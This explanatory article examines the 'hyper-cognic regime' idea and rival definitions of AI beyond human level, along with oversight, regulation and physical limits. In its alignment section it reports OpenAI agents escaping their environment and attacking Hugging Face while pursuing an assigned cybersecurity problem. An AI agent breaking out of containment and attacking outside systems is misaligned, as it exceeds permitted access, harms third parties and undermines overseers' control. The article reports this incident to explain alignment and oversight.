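# Hyper-cognic regimes: AI beyond human-level cognition, its oversight and its risks

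## What is a hyper-cognic regime?

A hyper-cognic regime is a hypothetical condition in which AI systems exchange decisions faster than the connections between them can reliably carry them. The term comes from an undated, self-published note by the Stability Engineering Institute, *Sub-Cognic, Super-Cognic, and Hyper-Cognic Regimes*. It is not established vocabulary, and searches of preprint servers, the medical literature, Wikipedia and the news found no use of it outside the Institute's own writings. In one of these, *Agentic AI Is doing something strange*, the unnamed author writes as a software engineer with four decades in the industry.

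Most readers will expect "hyper-cognic" to describe AI whose ability exceeds the human level, which researchers mostly call superintelligence. This differs from the word's actual meaning, but the two are easy to confuse, and they lead to different worries.

### Three regimes, sorted by speed

The Stability Engineering Institute compares AI systems to aircraft. Airliners, fighter jets and hypersonic vehicles obey the same physics, but engineers design them differently because new effects appear as speed rises. Shock waves form at the speed of sound, and plasma and extreme heat occur far beyond it. The Institute proposes that AI systems may cross comparable thresholds as their "interaction velocity" rises. This is roughly how quickly decisions and information pass between systems. Its limit is the "traction capacity" of the interfaces, the points where one program hands requests or data to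 another.

| Regime | Interaction velocity | The Institute's examples | What the Institute prescribes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-cognic | Below traction capacity | Accounting, HR systems, customer support | Human supervision and ordinary governance |
| Super-cognic | Near the threshold | Real-time fraud detection, autonomous logistics, military decision support | Monitoring and damping |
| Hyper-cognic | Deliberately beyond the threshold | Global financial ecosystems, national "cognitive grids", autonomous infrastructure networks | Continuous stabilisation on the scale of a power grid |

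The Institute places most existing enterprises in the sub-cognic regime. It expects many to stay there by choice, as airlines stay below the speed of sound, because slower systems cost less and are simpler to govern. Its hyper-cognic examples are possible future enterprises in which workflows modify themselves, which systems influence which keeps changing, and operators expect instability and try to survive it.

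The Institute's *Cognitive Hydroplaning* explains the threshold by analogy with a car, which hydroplanes when a film of water lifts its tyres off the road. The tyres and the road are both sound, but the driver has no grip. The paper suggests that something similar could happen between two pieces of software that each work properly. People who work through an interface pause, review and sleep, which gives them time to correct small mismatches, but machines leave few such gaps. One system begins to act on stale information and another on a slightly different version of the task, and the divergence grows even though every message still arrives. This eventually causes feedback loops and cascading failures, for which investigators can find no broken component.

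This is a fairly plausible description of how software can fail. Engineers who build systems out of many connected computers have dealt with stale data and runaway feedback for decades. The Institute relies on the flash crash, in which trading algorithms push prices down within minutes while the exchanges' own computers run normally. That is a fair example of a fast system going wrong without a faulty part, but it is weaker evidence for a new regime with new laws. Markets also crashed when people did all the trading, as in 1929, so the example doesn't show whether machine speed creates a new kind of failure or makes an old one happen faster.

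The Institute stresses that scale does not define the regimes. A small group of agents can be hyper-cognic if it interacts fast enough, and a massive one can stay sub-cognic if it does not. Whether this holds depends on how velocity is defined. If it is the time a message takes to pass from one agent to the next, the number of agents makes no difference. But if it is the number of messages that reach an interface each second, scale matters because adding agents raises that number. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while ten thousand can form nearly 50 million.

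The Institute does not choose between these readings, and it could hardly do so, since it gives no unit for interaction velocity or for traction capacity, no measurement of either and no data from any system. A real Mach number works because engineers can measure an aircraft's speed and the speed of sound in the same unit and divide one by the other. In the Institute's *When Cognition Goes Hypersonic* there is a "Cognitive Mach Number" as well:

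Cognitive Mach Number = cognitive velocity / governance response velocity

Above 1, AI systems outpace the institutions that govern them. But the Institute calls this a heuristic and the whole idea a postulate. It acknowledges that nobody has a validated model or an empirical threshold, and it does not define cognitive velocity. The frequencies in *Cognitive Hydroplaning* (1, 10 and 10,000 hertz) illustrate different settings in which the same agent might run, and are not thresholds.

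The notes also use different tests: one is based on traction capacity, a property of a software interface, and the other on governance response, a property of people and institutions. A payment system could run well within what its interfaces can handle and still act too fast for any human auditor to keep up, which would make it sub-cognic by the first test and past Mach 1 by the second. The Institute's *The GUDIYA Conjecture* instead sorts the regimes into human-scale, machine-assisted and machine-speed cognition. Stability Engineering's *Delivering Stabilization Using GCCS and Derivatives*, a later note from the same website, defines velocity as a derivative, V(t) = dX/dt, where X(t) is an agent's position in a "cognitive coordinate system". The coordinates include gain and latency, which one could measure, but also identity and intent, which would have to be turned into numbers before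 anyone could take their derivatives. The precise readings in that note, such as 8.4 seconds until an agent group leaves its safe range, come from an imagined control panel.

One simple test of whether such regimes exist would be to raise the rate at which a fixed set of agents exchange messages, record how often an agent acts on out-of-date or misread information, and look for a sharp bend in the curve. A bend at similar rates across different systems would be some evidence for distinct regimes, while a smooth rise would count against them.

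The Institute also offers a remedy called the GUDIYA Grid, infrastructure that would monitor AI systems and damp their interactions. The Grid is optional in the sub-cognic regime and mandatory in the hyper-cognic one, and *The GUDIYA Conjecture* describes it as selling "stabilization capacity". This commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence for the hypothesis, though it does not make the hypothesis false.

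### Speed and level are different things

Readers would expect the term to mean something closer to "hyper-intelligence" as other bodies use it. IEEE's *Hyper-intelligence*, an explanatory page from the professional association of electrical engineers, treats that word as a near-synonym for superintelligence. It means ability above the human level across a broad range of intellectual work, beyond even what the best-informed institutions achieve collectively. A companion page, IEEE's *Hyper-intelligent systems*, uses human experts as the threshold and adds that such systems would carry skills from one domain to another. Both definitions concern what a system can do, whereas the Stability Engineering Institute makes clear that it is asking about cognition that becomes faster but not smarter.

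A system's speed is how much it does per second, while its level is what it can do at all, given the time it needs. A trading algorithm may react in under a millisecond while following a rule that a clerk could apply, and running it a thousand times faster will not enable it to draft a contract. Another system might spend a month on each theorem but prove theorems that no mathematician can. Its traffic would not strain any interface, so it would be sub-cognic by the Institute's definition, even though it would be beyond human level in mathematics.

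A recent case shows how the two can mix. The Israeli news site ynet, in *ה-AI דוהר קדימה, ואפילו האנשים שבונים אותו מתחילים לפחד*, reported OpenAI's claim that an internal model had solved a central part of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel for about 88 hours. They produced a 165-page proof, which OpenAI checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step. (Researchers at New York University and Anthropic objected that the idea drew on parallel work of theirs.) Eighty-eight hours is very long for a trading algorithm but very short for a problem that mathematicians have worked on for decades. The run totaled about 880,000 agent-hours, so a single agent would have needed about a century to do what the parallel agents did in under four days. Ten thousand copies of the trading algorithm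 would never have found the proof, however, because running agents in parallel helps only if they can do useful mathematics.

Speed and level of cognition are different, but more of one can make up for less of the other. This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom could count "speed superintelligence", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, as a form of superintelligence. *Super-performance* (2023) makes a related distinction in a general model of cognition that covers both animals and machines. It separates "supersamplers", which take in their surroundings at very high frequency, from "superplanners", which have access to a large number of alternative scenarios. Planning over many scenarios does not amount to general ability, but the two terms distinguish how fast a mind takes things in from how much it can do with them.

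The meaning of "regime" is also unsettled. *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026), a speculative preprint, describes superintelligence as a regime in the physicist's sense, a phase like liquid or gas. In the proposed phase, overall activity stays stable while many collective patterns of activity relax at rates close to zero, and reasoning is slow motion along those patterns. The preprint thus associates superintelligence with slowness, while the Stability Engineering Institute associates its highest regime with extreme velocity, and neither account is established.

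### Models, agents and training on human feedback

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set through training rather than by hand. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. It produces an answer by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

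An agent is a model connected to tools and placed in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a web page or running code, and the surrounding software carries it out. The result goes back to the model as new input, and the model proposes the next action. According to ynet, Meta's personal agent Muse browses the web from a machine in Meta's cloud, keeps working when its user is offline, and can pay for purchases with single-use card numbers. Like a model that only answers questions, an agent can do harm through what people do with its answers, but it can also do harm directly through its own actions.

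Training usually begins with prediction: the model sees enormous amounts of text, and the training procedure shifts its parameters so that it predicts the next fragment better. The result is fluent but not especially helpful, since a question on the internet often precedes another question. Training on human feedback is the classic way to correct this. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual form they fit the scores so that

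P(a rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means that A should be chosen about 88% of the time. The developers then have the original model answer many requests, and they adjust it to favour high-scoring answers. They commonly subtract a penalty from the score if the model moves far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

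The procedure rewards what the reward model predicts raters would approve of. This is a reasonable stand-in for quality when raters can tell good work from bad. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check, such as software tests or a Lean verifier. No such check exists for a legal strategy or a policy memo, so the training signal is limited by how well raters can judge the work.

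### What the worry is about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI roughly as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, although some writers require much more. Superintelligence is far more capable than that. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes it as a system that vastly exceeds any human across all relevant domains, and allows that it could in principle be biological. "Beyond human level" is a looser phrase for any AI that outperforms people on some stated set of tasks, and it means little unless the writer specifies the people and the tasks.

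Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims match what its developers or users intend. It is separate from ability, since a very capable system can pursue the wrong aim effectively. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of the environment OpenAI was running them in and attacked Hugging Face, a technology firm. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, repeats the journalist Fareed Zakaria's explanation that OpenAI had given the agents a hard cybersecurity problem and had trained them to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, and that they broke in hoping to find ways to solve it. This is a commentator's reading of their behaviour, but if it is right, ordinarily good traits led to the attack when the agents took them further than their developers had in mind, without anyone training the agents to be hostile.

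Oversight is people's ability to judge what an AI system does and to correct or stop it. People need both abilities, because an off switch is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. A modest example is Sentinel, a separate control system that comes with Meta's Muse. It approves or blocks the agent's network access and sensitive actions. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it. An agent that evades its restrictions for a weekend has escaped oversight temporarily, but this is not loss of control if people can see how to regain control.

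The Stability Engineering Institute's *GUDIYA Grid Is the Countermeasure for Skynet* invokes the fear of autonomous systems that coordinate beyond meaningful human oversight. Speed alone could cause some of this, because nobody can review millisecond decisions one at a time. Greater ability poses a harder problem. An operator can slow a fast system down and read its records, but the extra time may not help if the operator cannot follow the reasoning.

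AI above the human level raises three questions. To count as above human level, which people must an AI surpass, on which tasks, and by how much? What happens to oversight when the overseer is less capable than the AI? Which arguments for expecting catastrophe require a superintelligence, and which would also hold for much weaker systems?

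## How is AI beyond human level defined?

Definitions of AI beyond human level differ mainly in whom the machine has to outperform. Some writers compare it with the cleverest individual, others with everybody who has the relevant skill, and one group at Google DeepMind with an organisation of tens of thousands of experts. The choice of definition can change forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but for full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of that gap is the time firms would need to put the machines to work. Rewording a question can also shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

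### From ultraintelligence to superintelligence

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) paraphrases as a machine that dominates all human intellectual activities. Good compared the machine with individuals, however clever, so it would have to outdo the best living physicist but not a whole physics department. The word "all" makes the definition strict, because a machine would not qualify if a gifted person could match it in even one activity.

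Good inferred from his definition that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any engineer at designing machines, because design is an intellectual activity. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's definition instead explicitly requires an ultraintelligent system to be able to improve its own architecture.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom relaxed "all" to "virtually all", tentatively defining a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He did not quantify "greatly" or list the domains. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes his wording in its collection of rival definitions. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's version of the definition includes scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among the domains, so technical brilliance alone would not be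 enough.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs much faster: at 10,000 times human speed, four years of work on a doctorate would take about three and a half hours.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation across many general domains.
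- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees without thinking any faster.

Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually develop the technology for the others. Only quality superintelligence requires thoughts that no person could have. A fast mind or a large group could meet his definition by doing enough ordinary human reasoning.

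### Levels of performance and breadth

Unlike Good's and Bostrom's definitions, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to grade systems that fall short of superintelligence. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th and "Exceptional" at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans.

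For every level above the lowest, Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. They would compare a system that writes English with fluent, literate adults, who are much harder to outperform than the world's population as a whole. They place the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at the Exceptional level for narrow systems. They give the Superhuman rating to AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, and to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a system that reaches the Superhuman level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

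A general system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* tasks. If it outperformed everyone at a third of them and was competent at the rest, it would count as Competent. An ASI could therefore still do worse than people at some tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, and they don't set a figure. They also leave open which tasks count and whether any are compulsory.

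In one respect this bar is lower than Bostrom's, because a system that is only slightly better than every person has still outperformed 100% of humans. But the last step up to it is large. If a billion people have a skill, a thousand of them are still better than a system that outperforms 99.9999% of them. Testing for the top level therefore requires finding the best people alive at each skill. Tournaments do this for chess and Go, but nobody knows who gives the best advice to a grieving friend, or who would be best at running a ministry.

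Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, they object that Morris and colleagues recognise only "narrow" and "general". The objection is fair, because a system that surpassed everyone in mathematics, programming and molecular biology but could do little else would fit neither label well, and it could matter a great deal.

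### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind first published in June 2026 and has since revised. By "AGI" they mean the usual median-person level, which Morris and colleagues call Competent. An ASI has to exceed what large groups of experts can do on virtually all tasks in virtually all domains of human activity. They chose groups partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and this comparison avoids having to decide whether those instances are one system or many.

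They compare an ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. An ASI has to outperform such groups reliably, and it should do so in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years, and the ASI would have at most one year to do better.

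The definition specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. At the extreme, people could always match an ASI by building one and asking it to do the task. The 2010 cutoff rules this out because it predates the current wave of deep learning. People may also use whatever arrangement works best, whether a group of the ideal size or its single best member. Without this rule, some comparisons would be silly, since ten thousand Go players voting on each move might well play worse than one champion.

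Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it because it would set a higher bar, possibly a much higher one if people can still contribute to an AI's work long after it has overtaken them. They also thought it would wrongly suggest that people were obsolete, when people would still be needed to use an ASI for things that people find worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to its cognitive work.

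The rejected definition has the practical advantage that it could be tested. An experimenter could give the same problems to a system alone and to the system working with a team of experts, and see whether the team helped. The definition that Genewein and colleagues kept can't be tested directly, because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and wait ten years. Anyone who applies it has to estimate what such a group would have achieved. Problems that a whole field has failed to solve for decades are the closest real substitute. OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem would be a success of this kind if it holds up, but it would cover only one problem, while the definition covers virtually all tasks.

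### A measure with no people in it

Genewein and colleagues do not insist on exact thresholds because they already have a formal measure of intelligence. Two of the co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed it almost two decades earlier. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a formula.

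They picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well things are going. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job can take this form. An agent's universal intelligence is

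Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in E

where the symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
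- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

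An environment's weight falls quickly as its description gets longer, from about one in a thousand at 10 bits to about one in a billion at 30 bits. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess takes many bits to describe, so winning at it adds almost nothing to the sum, and because Deep Blue gets little reward in the simple environments that carry most of the weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude trial-and-error learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

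This measure scores intelligence on a continuous scale, as a single real number that an agent can raise by doing slightly better in a few more environments. The formula makes no reference to people, so it doesn't define a value of Υ that separates human from superhuman. Its only reference point is the maximum, which belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI. Setting a threshold requires finding out what people score and then deciding how far above that the threshold should be. Legg and Hutter did not know the human score, and suspected that it might not be especially high, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

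Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for any agent, because nobody can calculate K in general. Finding a 500-bit description of an environment proves that K is at most 500, but proving that K is exactly 500 would require checking that no shorter program does the same job. Some of the shorter programs may run for a very long time, or forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones will stop. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable.

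Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not also have to serve as a test. They compare their definition with that of randomness in a sequence of digits, which is also exact but which nobody can fully check. They suggest estimating Υ by running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* mentions another way to avoid the problem, which is to favour environments that a computer can simulate quickly over those with short descriptions.

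A more awkward difficulty is that this measure, though it doesn't refer to human performance, still depends on a human decision about what counts as simple. Someone has to choose the reference computer, and K depends on its programming language. If that language included the rules of chess as a single instruction, chess would be a very simple environment, and Deep Blue would score much higher without having changed. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter expect it to make little difference among highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference computer is a simple one, but they concede that nobody has an elegant solution.

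### Four choices and three test cases

A usable definition of beyond-human AI must specify the tasks, the comparison class (the people or groups the system has to beat), the resources each side may use, and whether the system has to do well on average or even in the worst case. The five definitions differ on all four points, and some leave points unspecified.

| Definition | Tasks | Comparison class | Resources | Average or worst case |
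| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | All intellectual activities | Any individual, however clever | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, not further specified | Not stated, but speed and numbers can qualify a system | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks | Every individual | Human use of tools left open | Failure on some tasks allowed |
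| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years and 2010 technology for people, about a tenth of the time for the machine | Reliable success |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | None | Unlimited computing power | Average, weighted towards simple environments |

When comparing AI with people, it is easy to overlook the resources each has. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with a person driving without modern safety technology would be of little use to a buyer, because the real alternative is a driver who has that technology. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the machine's resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

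Their measure also does not account for speed, because the environment waits for the agent to move. A mind that takes a year to answer gets the same score as one that gives the same answer in a second, so Bostrom's speed superintelligence would score no higher than a slow copy of itself.

The difference between average and worst-case performance matters most where a single failure does serious harm. A Go program could win 9,999 games out of 10,000 against champions and still have a weakness that an amateur could learn to exploit. It would be superhuman on average but not in the worst case. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man gives a player $10 each of the first twelve times the player says yes, then shoots the player at the thirteenth yes. They consider yes the intelligent answer even then, given what the player knew. Their measure gives high scores to agents that make good bets,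 and such an agent can still fail badly in a particular environment.

Three hypothetical systems show how much the definitions differ. The first plays Go better than any champion and does nothing else. The second proves theorems better than the best mathematicians but is poor at planning. The third is a million copies of one system, each performing at about the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.

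| Definition | Go program | Great mathematician, poor planner | Million copies of an expert-level system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Not ultraintelligent | Not ultraintelligent | Only if the copies together far surpass any one person at everything |
| Bostrom | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent, since most domains need planning | A collective superintelligence if the copies work together well enough |
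| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman narrow AI | Superhuman at mathematics; general level depends on the other tasks | Each copy is Expert AGI; no stated rule for the group |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not ASI | Not ASI | ASI if the group beats the experts on virtually everything, in about a tenth of the time |
| Legg and Hutter | Very low score | Unknown, but poor planning is costly | Roughly the score of one copy, unless the group chooses better actions |

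The Go program would not count as superintelligent under any of these definitions, but the mathematician is harder to classify. By Legg and Hutter's measure, poor planning reduces an agent's reward even in very simple environments. They give the example of a playground slide, where an agent can rest at the bottom for a tiny immediate reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs. The measure gives more weight to environments that take fewer bits to describe, so the slide counts far more than research mathematics, which takes many bits and gets very little weight.

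The definitions differ most on the case of the million copies. Suppose the copies have to beat 20,000 experts who work for ten years. If the task divides perfectly and each copy works at human speed, a million copies can do the same 200,000 person-years of work in about ten weeks, well within the one-year limit. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, extra copies don't help, and the group needs about as long as people would. Identical copies may also share blind spots, which a varied group of experts would not. Genewein and colleagues do allow that a system that matches experts across a broad range of tasks, but doesn't exceed them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

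### Is there a human level to go beyond?

Definitions of AI beyond human level assume that "human level" means something. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives two reasons to doubt this in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. First, people differ enormously in their ability to do any kind of cognitive work, so there is no single human level. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, and abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines. An AI would then be far above people in some respects and well below them in others, however one defined the level.

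His first point is easier to answer, because a writer can name the comparison class. It could be the median adult, the best specialist or a large organisation, and each gives a usable level. But writers use the same word for different classes. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top experts at essentially all human cognitive tasks, which no human can do. Genewein and colleagues require only that a system reach the median person's level on most tasks, which is two steps lower on Aguirre's own scale of terms.

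Whether an AI system counts as more intelligent than a person can depend on how different abilities are weighted. Suppose that a system scores 100 at mathematics and 20 at planning, while a person scores 60 at both. The system is more intelligent if mathematics counts for more than half of the total, and the person is if it counts for less. The scores do not determine which weights to use. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* summarises work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who avoid a single total by reporting generality and capability separately. Generality concerns how the tasks an agent can solve are distributed, and capability is how far it gets on average as tasks become harder. Legg and Hutter produce a single scale by choosing weights that favour simple environments few people care about.

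The objection weakens as a system surpasses people at more tasks. A system that beat the best people at every task would rank above them under any weighting, so people could call it superhuman without agreeing on a scale. Bostrom, like Genewein and colleagues, comes close to this standard by requiring superiority in virtually all domains. Their definitions still allow exceptions, which can be serious. Long-term planning, for example, might account for only a few of a thousand listed tasks but be a large part of running a company or fighting a war.

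Aguirre's reply is more pragmatic. He accepts that his terms are reductive and mark points on continuous spectra, but he keeps them because they correspond to crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society. This is reasonable, since a continuous scale can still have important points, such as the boiling point of water on the temperature scale. But thresholds of this kind, such as the point at which AI could do most of the work of AI research, have to be found through evidence about AI's effects, not by refining the definition of intelligence.

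Human tests also may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data. A person who passes a hard exam can usually handle related problems that were not on it, but a model trained on thousands of similar exams may not be able to. Morris and colleagues partly address this concern by including the ability to learn new skills among the tasks that a general system should master, and by proposing a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks.

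### Definitions written for rules

Researchers can work with a vague threshold for AI beyond human level, but a government that wants to ban or license such systems needs a test for which ones cross it. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises run in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Like Bostrom's similar definition, this one does not specify how large the margin must be, which tasks count or who would measure performance. The Statement's conditions for lifting the ban are broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support, but it gives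 no threshold for either. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and its brevity may have helped it as a public appeal, but an inspector could not use it to decide whether a particular project was illegal.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in the 2026 conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, sets out such a ban in detail. It defines ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the limits it proposes are on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16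 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. At roughly 5 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower training threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

Inspectors could apply this test, but it doesn't measure superintelligence. According to figures from Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is four times the upper limit, and DeepSeek-R1 is nowhere near any definition of ASI. They set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

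The opposite error is also possible, because a limit that is safe today may become unsafe as better training methods let developers get more ability out of the same computation. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into such methods and allow the parties to change the thresholds. Sarma and colleagues write that regulators may find inputs such as computation easier to observe than ability, but that the same input can produce different levels of ability, and developers can try to stay just under the limit.

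The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump and six technology companies signed, has "Super Intelligence" in its title. According to the Associated Press, the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could carry out all three without anyone deciding whether a system is superintelligent.

Contracts can also use measurable substitutes for capability. According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Earnings can be checked, but they depend on prices, customers and competitors as much as on what the system can do. The definition would therefore exclude a brilliant system that OpenAI never sold, and might include a mediocre one that was marketed well.

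The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind call for stronger safeguards when a system shows a specific dangerous capability, as Sarma and colleagues describe. They therefore avoid the question of general level. A system could have dangerous skills in cyberattack or biology long before it met any definition of superintelligence. Focusing on specific capabilities gives testers something definite to look for, provided the developers have thought of those capabilities in advance.

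## How far above human ability could a machine get?

No known law of physics or computation limits machines to human ability, and digital systems can gain from larger computers in ways that brains can't. How far machines could surpass people depends on the task. A machine might become far better than people at proving theorems, but no machine will be much better than people at predicting a fair coin toss.

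### What a larger computer adds

An AI system is a file of code and parameters. Its operators can run the file on any sufficiently powerful computer, pause it, speed it up or copy it. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages this gives AI over biological intelligence, all of which increase with computing power.

| Advantage | What it amounts to | What more computing power adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
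| Input and output speed | A language model takes in several books in seconds, while a person needs six or seven hours for one | More text, images or sensor readings per second |
| Processing speed | Each step of reasoning can run faster, and many lines of reasoning can run side by side | Faster chips shorten the steps, and extra chips allow more attempts at once |
| Memory | Models already memorise large parts of the internet and could hold far more in working memory than a person can | More material in view at once, with quicker access to it |
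| Moving between computers | A system can leave an old machine for a better one, perhaps while it is running | Every new generation of hardware becomes an upgrade for the same system |
| Exact copying | A copy has the original's memories as well as its code | The number of copies that can run at once rises with the hardware |
| Shared experience | Copies can pool records of what they did, or the adjustments to their parameters that they learned from it | More copies collect more experience, and faster links spread it |

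Training another surgeon takes more than a decade, but copying a program takes only a spare computer. A thousand copies working for a day collect almost three years of experience between them, and each could have all of it the next morning. Genewein and colleagues caution that recordings of another agent's decisions don't always teach good decision-making. One reason is that a recording can leave out what the agent knew when it chose.

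These advantages would help even a system that reasons no better than an ordinary person. AI would level off at the human level only if larger computers stopped helping at exactly that point. This would be an odd coincidence, because the brain's size and its power supply of about 20 watts reflect the needs of a primate's body rather than any general fact about thinking. Genewein and colleagues consider such a plateau unlikely, "at least" for groups of AI systems, which leaves open the possibility that individual systems stall near the human level while large organisations of them go much further.

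Digital systems have disadvantages too. Analogue hardware such as the brain could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also cite an argument by Neil Lawrence that people think in compact, general ideas because speech is much slower than thought. To communicate at all, people need good internal models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange data very quickly has less need of such models and may never form them.

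### Limits on any intelligence

Some of the limits that Genewein and colleagues list come from physics, and most of those are far from being reached. Landauer's principle, for example, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip uses around 1.4 × 10^−12 joules for each arithmetic operation. Even if every operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses several hundred thousand times the minimum energy.

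The speed of light becomes a constraint sooner. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth, and in that time a chip running at two billion cycles per second completes more than a hundred million cycles. The parts of a system spread across several continents would therefore have to work mostly on their own, much as the offices of a large company do.

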